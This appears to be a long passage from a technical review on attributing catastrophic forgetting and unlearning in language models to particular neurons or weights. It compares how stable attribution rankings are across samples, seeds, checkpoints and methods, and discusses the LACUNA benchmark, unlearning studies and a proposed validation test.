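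Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ should make a steady change take 3.3 times as long and a noisy one 11 times as long. Across three learning rates, the suppression of deleted rules slowed as expected for a steady change, and the decay of the representations slowed as expected for a noisy one. Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The deleted rules then settled at a low but stable rate, while the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. A strong enough pull towards the old weights preserved the representations but did not prevent the suppression.

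The separation was narrower in a model with 34 million parameters, trained on documents that mix English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate after about step 100, well after it had stopped writing French. When bilingual training resumed before that point, French came back immediately, but relearning was much slower afterwards. However, relearning speed is an imperfect measure of stored knowledge. In the grammar experiment, relearning slowed while the representations were still intact, because the model had to undo an increasingly strong suppression.

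Palit and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both find that models lose access to old knowledge quickly and lose the knowledge itself slowly, but they attribute the slow loss to different causes. Palit and colleagues, who used biographies, attribute it to errors on the new facts and find that it pulls old facts towards particular new answers. Luo and colleagues, who used a grammar, attribute it to noise in the updates and find that it continues after the model's behavior has settled. They removed rules without adding any, so the difference may simply reflect the data.

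### How the answer changes with the time of measurement

Because the two kinds of forgetting occur at different times, an attribution depends on when it ends. Suppose that adding a common shift raises the old loss by 2.0 nats and removing it later lowers the loss by 1.7, while individual drift adds 0.1 nats in the early period and 0.5 in the later one. A path attribution that ends when the old loss peaks gives the shift +2.0 and the drift +0.1. Over the whole run, the scores are +0.3 and +0.6. If different weights carry the shift and the drift, the two attributions rank different weights highest, and both are correct, because the weights that carry the shift raise the old loss in the early period and lower it in the later one.

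An intervention in Palit and colleagues' small model confirms that the choice of when to measure recall can reverse a result. They removed the part of every update that lay along the shared direction, which prevented the collapse entirely. This part of the updates was therefore responsible for nearly all the forgetting at the low point. After 5,000 steps, however, recall of the old facts was 45 percent with the intervention and 51 percent without it. A researcher who tested only then would conclude that changes along the shared direction had done no lasting harm.

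How much the location moves depends on the size of the units. In the attention-only transformer, the value and output matrices accounted for 84 percent of the common shift at the end of the collapse and 85 percent after the recovery, so the location stayed the same at the level of modules. But the largest direction in the weight updates, which at first matched the shift fairly well (with a cosine of 0.75), matched it much less by step 1,200 (0.22). Palit and colleagues did not compute forgetting scores for single weights, so we can only infer that a ranking of weights or neurons would change as much.

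### A direction is not a list of neurons

Removing one direction from a weight matrix means subtracting a matrix $\lambda\,u v^{\top}$, where $v$ describes which inputs trigger the change, $u$ describes what it adds to the output, and $\lambda$ is its size. In Llama 3.2 1B, the matrix that carries the output of one layer's 8,192 neurons has almost 17 million weights. A single direction in this matrix can be described with about 10,000 numbers, but removing it generally changes every weight a little.

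A list of neurons captures such a change badly. If the entries of $v$ follow a bell curve and old inputs activate the neurons in the same pattern, restoring the outgoing weights of the 1 percent of neurons with the largest entries would remove about 8 percent of the shift, and restoring those of the top 10 percent would remove about 44 percent. Restoring these weights would also erase whatever else they had learned. Scores for single weights would be no clearer, because each score is a product of factors that can have either sign. One harmful shift can therefore show up as millions of weights that drive forgetting and millions that resist it. A short list of neurons would work if $v$ had only a few large entries, so the distribution of its entries is worth checking in each case.

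Directions also have limits. Zheng and colleagues recorded the direction in which the first steps of fine-tuning undid the old task, and the directions from ten trials had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4 with each other. When they blocked the average of these directions in a new run, accuracy on the old questions reached just 13 percent. Palit and colleagues took each direction from the run they were repairing, which may be one reason their edit worked better. But a direction from the same run doesn't always help. Han and colleagues recovered almost nothing by subtracting the shared movement of unused output embeddings from a finished model.

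## Whether the same units are found again

Suppose the hospital scores every neuron with 500 anatomy questions and lists the 100 that contributed most to the forgetting. If it repeats this with 500 other anatomy questions and gets a different list, at least one of the lists is a poor guide to which neurons matter for anatomy in general. A score is stable if it selects mostly the same units after a change that should not matter.

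Five changes are worth making to test whether attribution finds the same units again. A new sample of questions, or a new wording of the same ones, leaves the network unchanged, so any disagreement comes from the measurement or its inputs. A new training seed or a later checkpoint gives a different network, in which other units may really be responsible. A new scoring method may measure something different; for example, an importance score doesn't measure forgetting. It makes sense to change the sample first, because a difference between seeds is hard to interpret if the units found already vary with the questions.

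Neurons can be compared across fine-tuning seeds because every run starts from the same trained model, so neuron 17 of a layer begins each run with the same weights. If two networks start from different random weights, neurons with the same number have no particular relation to each other.

### Agreement and chance

In the table, $n$ is the number of units, $k$ is the length of the list, $f = k/n$, and $p$ is the share of parameters labeled as causing forgetting.

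| Measure | What it compares | Value for unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | The order of all the units | 0 |
| Top-$k$ overlap | The share of one list that is also on the other | $k/n$ |
| Jaccard index | Units on both lists, divided by units on either | about $f/(2-f)$ |
| Agreement of sign | The share of parameters with the same label both times | $p^2+(1-p)^2$ |

With 10,000 neurons, two random lists of 100 share one neuron on average, or 1 percent. Longer lists agree more by chance. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives an expected Jaccard index of 0.053 for two random lists that each contain a tenth of the items. Signs, which label whether a parameter drives forgetting, agree by chance half the time if the labels split evenly. If 76 percent of parameters drive forgetting, about the highest share that Yang and colleagues report, two unrelated sets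 of labels agree on 64 percent.

A rank correlation can be low even when the top of the list is stable, because it also includes thousands of neurons with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise. The chance level of overlap between two lists is calculated as if every neuron were equally likely to appear. If a score favors neurons with large activations, two lists will overlap more than this even when they are for different abilities, so a list for an unrelated ability is a better baseline than a random one.

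### How often a label has the wrong sign

Labels of driving and resisting parameters depend on gradients that researchers estimate from a sample. If a parameter's gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across examples, the average over $n$ examples has the wrong sign with probability

$$q = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt n\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a mean of 0.01 standard deviations and 1,000 examples, $\sqrt n\,|\mu|/\sigma$ is 0.316 and $q$ is about 38 percent.

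The label comes from the sign of the product of an old gradient and a new one, so it is wrong when exactly one of them has the wrong sign. If each has the wrong sign with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, this happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. The last column below gives the share of labels that would agree if someone repeated the whole calculation with fresh examples.

| Mean gradient divided by standard deviation | Gradient has wrong sign | Label is wrong | Two repetitions agree |
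|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 11% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

At the lowest ratio, the labels are barely more accurate than coin flips, and reducing the error to 5 percent would take about 38,000 old examples and as many new ones. The ratios are illustrative, since real ones vary between parameters and models.

The problem is smaller in two cases. If a score uses a parameter's actual change, as path attribution does, only the old gradient has to be estimated, so the error at the lowest ratio is 38 percent instead of 47. If the hospital cares only about its 500 questions, their average gradient is exact, because the sampling error arises when those questions are used to represent anatomy in general.

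Large scores are more reliable than small ones because, at the same noise level, a larger mean gradient is less likely to have the wrong sign. A sum over many parameters can also be accurate even when many of their labels are wrong, because the mislabeled parameters mostly contribute little. But some scores are large only because the parameter's gradient is unusually noisy, so it is better to rank parameters by the score divided by its standard error.

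### New samples and new wordings

The stability measurements below come from other attribution tasks. Most concern the units a model uses for some ability, and none scores units by how much their change during fine-tuning raised the loss on old tasks. The closest result from work on forgetting is the high overlap between the two sets of rows that Wang and colleagues selected, but their score measures importance, and the two sets of questions used to select the rows were not independent.

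Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the search for circuits. Their units are edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They score an edge by replacing its signal with the signal from an altered input and measuring the effect on the model's answer. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this effect across inputs was often about half the mean when they computed the effect exactly, and often larger than the mean when they used a gradient approximation.

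Even that is far less noise than in the table above. If the standard deviation equals the mean, ten examples give the right sign 99.9 percent of the time. Yet the circuits still changed when Méloux and colleagues resampled the data 100 times and repeated the search. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two lists of equal length with that index share about 72 percent of their edges. Getting the signs right does not ensure a stable list, because tiny differences between edges near the cutoff decide which ones are included. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

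Rewording the prompts gave a higher index, 0.799, and drawing new examples from the same generator gave 0.790. The second figure is puzzling because two fresh samples should differ at least as much as two resamples of one dataset. The tests may have differed in some other way.

Rewording changed the results more when the target was a single fact. In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to reword each of 1,000 facts four times, then looked for where GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, stored each version. The lists of knowledge neurons, with about 15 neurons per fact, overlapped by 37.3 percent between wordings. Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores one internal state at a time to see whether the answer returns. It produced lists of three layers, which overlapped by 32.7 percent. Circuits coincided in only 7.2 percent of cases.

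These figures have very different chance levels. GPT-J has 28 layers, so two random choices of three layers share 11 percent on average, while two random lists of 15 neurons share almost nothing. The neuron lists therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, although part of that overlap may come from neurons that rank high for almost any fact, as in *Darkness Visible*.

A further test compared how knowledge neurons and random neurons affect the answer. Doubling the activations of the knowledge neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1 percent of facts, against 72.3 percent for an equal number of random neurons. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4 percent of facts, but zeroing random neurons lowered it more often, for 82.6 percent. These percentages reflect only the direction of each effect, so the knowledge neurons may still have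 had larger effects.

The lists became much steadier when Huang, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores over whole datasets of 700 to 2,400 examples. They split each dataset in two and used each half separately to locate neurons. The two lists shared 84 to 98 percent of their neurons, although each contained less than 0.3 percent of all MLP neurons. Agreement rose with the number of examples, as it would if much of the instability for single facts were noise.

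### New seeds and later checkpoints

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained small text classifiers that differed only in their seeds and found that 40 to 60 percent of the most important input words changed. Because this result concerns words, it does not carry over directly to neurons. In work on forgetting, the seed affects at least the outcome of an intervention, since the share of forgetting that Han and colleagues prevented in one model varied about tenfold between seeds.

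Different runs may also forget different answers. Daga and Ramu recorded which training images a classifier got right and later got wrong during fine-tuning. The rates at which it forgot individual images had rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 between seeds. The researchers stress that this is not the same as forgetting an earlier task. If answers learned before fine-tuning behave similarly, two runs will forget partly different answers, and different units may be responsible in each run.

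Some reports of small seed variance concern only the attribution method. In *NeST* (2026), the seed affects a simple classifier that picks out neurons linked to safety, while the language model stays fixed. Across seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 90 percent for most models and by 63 to 74 percent for Qwen 2.5 and Phi, with most of the changes among borderline neurons.

Arora and colleagues' method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns a ranking of units by gradient descent. At each step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked units, replaces the others with their values on a different input, and adjusts the units' scores to preserve the model's original answer. Over three seeds, its average benchmark score was 2.03 with a standard deviation of 0.038, though for one pair of model and test the standard deviation was 0.426 on a mean of 2.50. The benchmark measures how well the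 top-ranked units preserve the model's behavior. Different units could produce the same score, so the small variation in the average doesn't show that the method finds the same units with each seed.

The best measurements across checkpoints come from pretraining. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", through the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and listed the 5 percent of neurons that responded most to each. Measuring twice at the same checkpoint, with freshly generated prompts, gave lists that shared 84 percent of their neurons, so that is the most overlap to expect between checkpoints. Near the end of training, lists from checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart shared only about 54 percent.

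A list of units can go out of date while the model's ability barely changes. For the 16 elements where Wilam could measure it, the loss on tokens that Python's grammar largely dictates was mostly flat after the first 4 percent of training. At the end of training, removing the units on the current list raised this loss by 0.40 nats more than removing a random set. Removing the units listed at the 4 percent mark raised it by 0.14 nats more, too little to distinguish from the effect of removing a random set.

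Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than this, but even checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, around the 4 percent mark, shared only about 66 percent of their lists. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that in two small models, only 12 to 29 percent of the top 200 neurons for naming capitals and matching verbs to subjects were the same after instruction tuning, although their distribution over layers stayed the same. This is evidence that importance lists change with fine-tuning, but not that the changes cause forgetting.

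### New scoring methods

Changing the method can change most of the components it identifies. Méloux and colleagues searched Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for the circuit it uses to complete a range of years with a later year. One version of their method found a circuit of 28 edges. Another, which used the median effect over examples and a different replacement signal, found a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the first. Yet the two circuits matched the full model's answers on 81 and 80 percent of inputs, respectively.

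Arora and colleagues compared their rankings with those of weaker gradient-based methods. The rankings of attention heads were similar, and most of the disagreement was about MLP blocks. Claims about MLP neurons may therefore need more checking against a second method than claims about attention heads.

### Useful edits from unstable rankings

When listing many items, such as the 88 constellations, Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes repeat one entry until they reach the length limit. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recorded six such loops in each of two models. They scored every neuron in one layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the repeated token's log-probability. Recordings from the same prompt differed only in the random choices made during generation, but their neuron rankings had little in common.

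| | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, same prompt | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| Rank correlation, different prompts | 0.007 | 0.138 |
| Top-100 overlap, same prompt | 0.097 | 0.205 |
| Top-100 overlap, different prompts | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| Top-100 overlap by chance | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The researchers used the rankings only to suggest candidates, then chose among the resulting edits by generating complete answers. In E4B, setting three neurons to zero reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 answers, with new seeds and mostly reworded prompts. In 31B, setting 1,062 neurons to zero reduced them from 13 to 3. As a control, they made five edits of the same size to random neurons in the same layer. The chosen edit beat all five in E4B, with and without the model's reasoning mode, and in 31B with reasoning. An edit no better than random would beat all five one time in six, so each comparison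 is weak evidence alone, but together they support the edits.

The results for two other models were mixed. The single neuron in the paper's title is from E2B, the smallest model. Reversing its effect removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to choose the neuron, but only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 new answers.

An unstable ranking can produce a good edit if many units are interchangeable. Suppose that 1,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons support the loop equally. Which 100 of them top the ranking then depends on noise, so two lists share only about 10 percent of their neurons. But the lists are equally good, because removing any of them takes away a tenth of the support for the loop, while removing 100 random neurons takes away only about a hundredth.

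In E2B, zeroing the three neurons that most favored the loop left 4 of the 13 loops, and Lazaridis and colleagues infer that other neurons could keep those going. But different loops may also depend on different neurons. In 31B, zeroing neurons that ranked high for two prompts left at least 9 of 13 loops, while zeroing all the neurons from separate lists for each prompt removed every loop. The shared lists had at most 33 neurons and the combined list had 1,062, so the comparison doesn't settle whether different loops depend on different neurons.

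Interchangeable units cause more trouble for a freezing test because the units left unfrozen can cause the damage instead. If the hospital froze 100 of 1,000 such neurons, the test could make them look harmless, even though they caused a tenth of the damage in the original run.

### Stable rankings of the wrong units

A ranking of neurons can be perfectly stable and still be unrelated to forgetting, as it would be if neurons were ranked by their position in the file. Attribution scores can have the same problem when they are biased, because the bias repeats with every sample. Under Adam, for example, the plain gradient product gives near-zero scores to the output embeddings of unused tokens even though those embeddings drift, and more data would not correct this.

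In *Capability Localization*, the list of neurons for school mathematics in Llama 2 7B is highly repeatable but not specific to mathematics. The lists from two halves of the dataset overlapped by 96 percent, but the mathematics neurons also overlapped by about 40 percent with the neurons for recognizing emotions in text. Setting the mathematics neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the emotion test by 16 points, slightly more than the 14 points from zeroing the emotion neurons. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute the overlap to skills that both tasks need, such as language comprehension. The score may also be high for neurons that affect the output whatever the task.

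### Why larger units are usually steadier

Adding up the scores of a neuron's weights averages out their errors. Suppose that a neuron has 6,144 weights, each with a true score of 0.316 standard errors, so that each estimate has the wrong sign 38 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. If the true scores all have the same sign and the errors are independent, the sum is about 25 standard errors from zero and almost certainly has the right sign. This advantage can disappear when scores of opposite sign cancel. If 3,100 of the weights drive forgetting and 3,044 resist it, the sum is only 0.23 standard errors from zero and has the wrong sign 41 percent of the time. Correlated errors also reduce the benefit, and they are likely because the weights of one neuron share an activation.

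Pooling also helps when units are interchangeable, because it no longer matters which member of the group receives the attribution. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Behavior to Provenance* when they attributed the behavior of a model for tabular data to the synthetic tasks in its training set. With their best method, the rank correlation between repetitions was 0.85 for single tasks and 0.91 for groups of tasks that shared a generating mechanism. The correlation was higher for groups under all four methods, by 0.02 to 0.06.

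However, larger units are not always stable. Causal tracing chose different layers for different wordings of a fact, and in the recorded loops of Gemma 4, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one the researchers had edited. To choose a unit size, the hospital could split its old questions in half, score parameters, neurons and modules separately on each half, and compare the results. It would have grounds to name a location only at the sizes where the two halves agree well above chance.

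## Checking attributions against known locations

Suppose two methods score the neurons in the hospital's model and list the same 100 as the cause of the forgetting. Both may be right, or both may favor neurons with large activations. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that judging one attribution method by another is circular. If researchers treat one method's picks as the true location, a second method's result shows only whether the two agree. Adding a third method doesn't help if it has the same bias. A freezing test gives independent evidence, but it changes the training run that the scores describe.

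Researchers can test an attribution method by choosing where the knowledge will go before the model learns it. They pick some parameters at random, train the model on new information while updating only those parameters, and then check whether the method finds them.

### Sentences written into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1 percent of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model memorized the sentence. They then ranked the neurons with five attribution methods. The table shows what percentage of the chosen neurons appeared in the top 1 percent of each ranking.

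| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 |
| Zero-Out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Activation size | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming come from network pruning, where they are used to find neurons that a network can do without. Zero-Out removes each neuron in turn and measures the rise in loss. All five methods beat chance, but integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, missed about 96 percent of the right neurons in GPT-2 XL. Approximation error probably doesn't explain this, since Zero-Out measures the effect of each removal directly and did no better in that model.

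A more likely reason is that these are importance scores, which can be high for neurons that did not change when the model learned the sentence. Anyone with the original model could find the chosen neurons without attribution by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. The hospital could also compare its weights this way, but it would still not know which changes did harm.

Chang and colleagues also tested passages that the models had memorized in pretraining, whose true locations nobody knows. Removing the 0.5 percent of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7 percent of the target passage's tokens on average. But with every method, removing enough neurons to erase the target also damaged other memorized passages. The five methods ranked in the same order as in the first test, which is some evidence that results from artificial locations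 carry over to text a model has learned naturally.

### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues built their test for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information. Here the information is personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They confined it to known weights as follows:

1. Divide 1,200 invented people into six groups, and assign each group a different random 5 percent of the model's individual weights. The input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers are off limits.
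2. Continue pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of general text, mixed with 3.4 billion tokens about the people. General text may change any weight. For a text about a person, set the gradient to zero everywhere except in the weights of that person's group.
3. Train the last two layers to answer questions, using 150 of the people as examples. From the others, keep those whose details the model can now recite.
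4. Use three groups as the people to remove and three as the people to keep.

The experiment used OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, neither model memorized enough details to be useful. A classifier trying to recognize the chosen weights did little better than guessing, so the procedure leaves no obvious trace of their location.

The researchers tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. MemFlex uses gradients to pick modules where the information to remove differs from the information to keep, and trains only those. AlphaEdit changes MLP output matrices in five early and middle layers, chosen based on earlier causal tracing. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on answers to keep, but changes only the weights that store the unwanted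 details.

To measure precision, they scored each weight by how far a method had moved it, or by how far the method had reversed the change from learning the details. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the right groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means no relation at all. For each method, they tried several such scores and reported the highest. These are the results for email addresses:

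| Method | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B | Address tokens still correct, 1B | Address tokens still correct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

SimNPO removed most of the addresses, but its changes had almost no relation to the weights that stored them. Its precision was slightly above 0.5, but even that may not mean it targeted the people whose addresses it was supposed to remove. When Boglioni and colleagues counted the weights for all six groups as correct, SimNPO's precision in the smaller model was 0.519. If it had changed the weights for the people to keep as much as those for the people to remove, its precision when counting only the three groups to remove would be about 0.516, almost exactly what they found.

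OracleGrad's precision is high by design, because it could change no other weights. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues also retrained each model on details of people outside the test and then prompted it repeatedly for the removed ones. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, although SimNPO did equally well on phone and license numbers. They conclude that precise targeting makes removal more robust. But they did not run OracleGrad's training objective on an equally large random set of weights, so the benefit could also come from the objective or from training fewer weights.

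### What the scattered weights can test

The chosen weights have no structure, so the test only suits methods that work on single weights. In a neuron with 6,144 weights, about 920 belong to the three groups to be removed, and the share lies between 14 and 16 percent in about 95 percent of such neurons. The share is also nearly the same in every module, so no module or neuron is a better choice than another. A method like MemFlex can therefore hardly score above 0.5 unless it also moves the right weights within a module. Boglioni and colleagues found that precision was no higher inside the modules that MemFlex and AlphaEdit changed. They had also tried assigning whole neurons and attention heads to each group, and the models memorized about equally well. That version would suit a test of neuron scores.

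LACUNA artificially confines the details to a chosen 5 percent of the weights, but the model still needs its other weights to read a name and produce an answer, so a high importance score outside that 5 percent may be correct. In an ordinary model, any weight could have helped to store a given detail, and there may be no small set to find. So although a method that fails on LACUNA has missed a location that existed, one that succeeded would still not show that ordinary knowledge is stored in a particular location.

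### Whether a correct location helps

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely predicted which layers were best to edit, although many researchers assume that one should change knowledge where the model stores it. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and replaced each answer with a false one, using ROME, a method that edits one MLP matrix at a time. The correlation between a layer's tracing effect for a fact and the success of editing that layer was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

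This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But when they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, and that tracing shows where a model carries a fact while it computes an answer, which may not be the best place to change it.

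Causal tracing might also have found the wrong layers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled out this explanation by choosing where the model would store the answers. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,600 questions about invented authors. Then they taught each model 400 more answers, letting only the outgoing weights of a random 10 percent of neurons change. To remove these 400 answers, they trained either the same neurons or an equal number of others.

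The right neurons gave a better average result than the wrong ones in nine of 16 comparisons and a worse one in the other seven. The comparisons covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of how well a method balances removal against retention. Most of the differences were tiny, and none was close to statistically significant. In a separate experiment where the location was not known, neurons picked by three existing attribution methods did worse than randomly chosen ones on the measure that covers the whole course of unlearning.

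The wrong neurons can work as well as the right ones. Suppose the right neurons add 5 to the raw score of an author's birthplace. Unlearning can remove that 5 or train other neurons to subtract 5, and the model gives the same answer either way. Lee and colleagues found support for this kind of substitution when they trained each set of neurons to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the 400 answers. The wrong neurons came about as close as the right ones.

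### Removal that lasts

The two ways of removing the 5 may differ if the model is trained further. If other neurons subtract 5 from every birthplace, relearning a few birthplaces could undo the subtraction and bring back the rest, much as Zheng and colleagues recovered old facts by training on other facts. Lee and colleagues measured how well the model still gave the answers, which would not reveal this difference.

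Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested relearning in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts learned in pretraining, such as which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into a lookup stage, in which MLPs add the sport to the representation of the athlete's name, and an extraction stage, in which later components turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's hidden states and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers to make the model give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they trained the whole model, components picked by causal tracing, and random components, with the last two matched to the MLPs in number of parameters.

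Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after any other edit. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back about 20 percent of the removed information after edits to the lookup layers, and as much as 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing. The researchers also found fewer traces of the original sports in the hidden states after lookup-layer edits, but this evidence is partly circular because they looked for traces with the same kind of classifier they had used to choose the layers. The relearning test was informative for only one of their tasks. In another, where they changed the sport of every basketball player, the location of the edit mattered much less.

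These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different kinds of location. Lee and colleagues spread both the right and the wrong neurons over all the layers, so they tested whether the choice of neurons to train within each layer matters. Guo and colleagues tested which layers to train. The choice of layers could matter even if the choice of neurons within them does not, which would fit LoKI's results, where spreading the training evenly over layers reduced forgetting more than choosing unimportant rows did. The studies also tested different kinds of knowledge. Facts from pretraining may depend on a lookup mechanism that plays no part in answers forced into random neurons.

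A third paper, *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (2024), reports that localization helps, again without a known location to check against. Its method resets the parameters it ranks as most critical and then fine-tunes them. The paper reports that this outperformed both full-parameter unlearning and other localized methods.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, account for the difference in scale. To remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks, they first look for the modules involved by swapping activations between matched harmful and harmless prompts and measuring how the score of the right answer changes. Within those modules, they rank single weights by the size of weight times gradient and change only the top ones. They claim a causal role for the modules, because they intervened on them, but describe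 the selection of weights as attribution only. In Qwen3 8B, changing 1 percent of the parameters lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 62.1 to 41.2 percent and preserved 96.1 percent of general performance. Given Lee and colleagues' results, this success can't confirm that the selected weights were the right ones. The same applies to *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts a model's components into those to change, those to leave alone and those that both goals depend on, then judges the sorting by how well unlearning works.

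### From deliberate removal to forgetting

All these researchers removed or replaced knowledge on purpose, whereas fine-tuning damages old abilities as a side effect. Some of their conclusions still apply. For example, a successful intervention on a set of units doesn't prove that they were the right ones.

When Lee and colleagues trained the wrong neurons, the model stopped giving the 400 answers, even though the neurons that stored them could not change. So even if the hospital found and froze all the neurons that store its model's anatomy knowledge, the model could still lose access to that knowledge. The experiment shows that such a loss is possible but not how common it is in ordinary fine-tuning, because unlearning pushes a model towards it and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

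The finding that many locations work equally well applies to choosing which changes to make to remove a fact, not to identifying what caused forgetting. Forgetting has already happened, through particular changes to particular weights, and other changes that could have had the same effect are not responsible for it. LACUNA's low figures also do not count against forgetting scores, because none of the unlearning methods uses such a score.

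### A test for forgetting scores

To test forgetting scores in the same way, one would have to know both where a model stores an ability and which changes damaged it. The test could work like this:

1. Teach a model facts about invented people, letting only the neurons in a set $S$ change. Restore $S$ to its earlier values in a copy, and check that the facts disappear.
2. Fine-tune the model on two kinds of new data. Data that conflict with the old facts may change only a set $D$. Harmless data may change only another set, $N$, of the same size.
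3. Restore $D$ and $N$, separately and together, and measure the old loss each time.
4. Compute importance scores before fine-tuning and forgetting scores for the fine-tuning run, without using the lists of neurons. Check whether the importance scores pick out $S$ and the forgetting scores pick out $D$.

The set $N$ is essential because without it, $D$ would contain all the weights that changed, and one could find them by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. The weights in $N$ should also move about as far as those in $D$, so that the size of a change can't be used to tell whether it is harmful.

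The third step checks that the test has a single correct answer. Suppose fine-tuning raises the old loss from 1.0 to 1.6 nats. If restoring $D$ brings it back to 1.0 and restoring $N$ leaves it at 1.6, then $D$ accounts for the full 0.6, whichever set changes first. Path scores should then add up to about +0.6 over $D$ and about zero over $N$, provided the two sets also did not interact along the path. But if restoring $N$ alone lowers the loss to 1.3, the sets interact. $D$'s share is then 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which set changes first, and the run can't serve as a standard.

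Even a good run gives the right answer only for whole sets, because some neurons in $D$ may have changed in ways that helped and so may not get positive scores. The test is also worth running both with $D$ inside $S$, where fine-tuning overwrites the stored facts, and with $D$ outside $S$, where it can only make them inaccessible. In the second case, a method that measures importance instead of forgetting would pick $S$, even though no weights in $S$ had changed.

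A forgetting score that failed this test would deserve little trust on the hospital's model. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the test is designed to avoid the interactions among all the weights that occur in ordinary fine-tuning.

None of these studies has run such a test, nor have Yang and colleagues or Han and colleagues in their work on forgetting. Much of the first step is already done, because Boglioni and colleagues released their models with the lists of chosen weights. Because those weights are scattered, they could be used to test scores for individual parameters, but testing neuron scores would require a new model with whole neurons assigned to each group.
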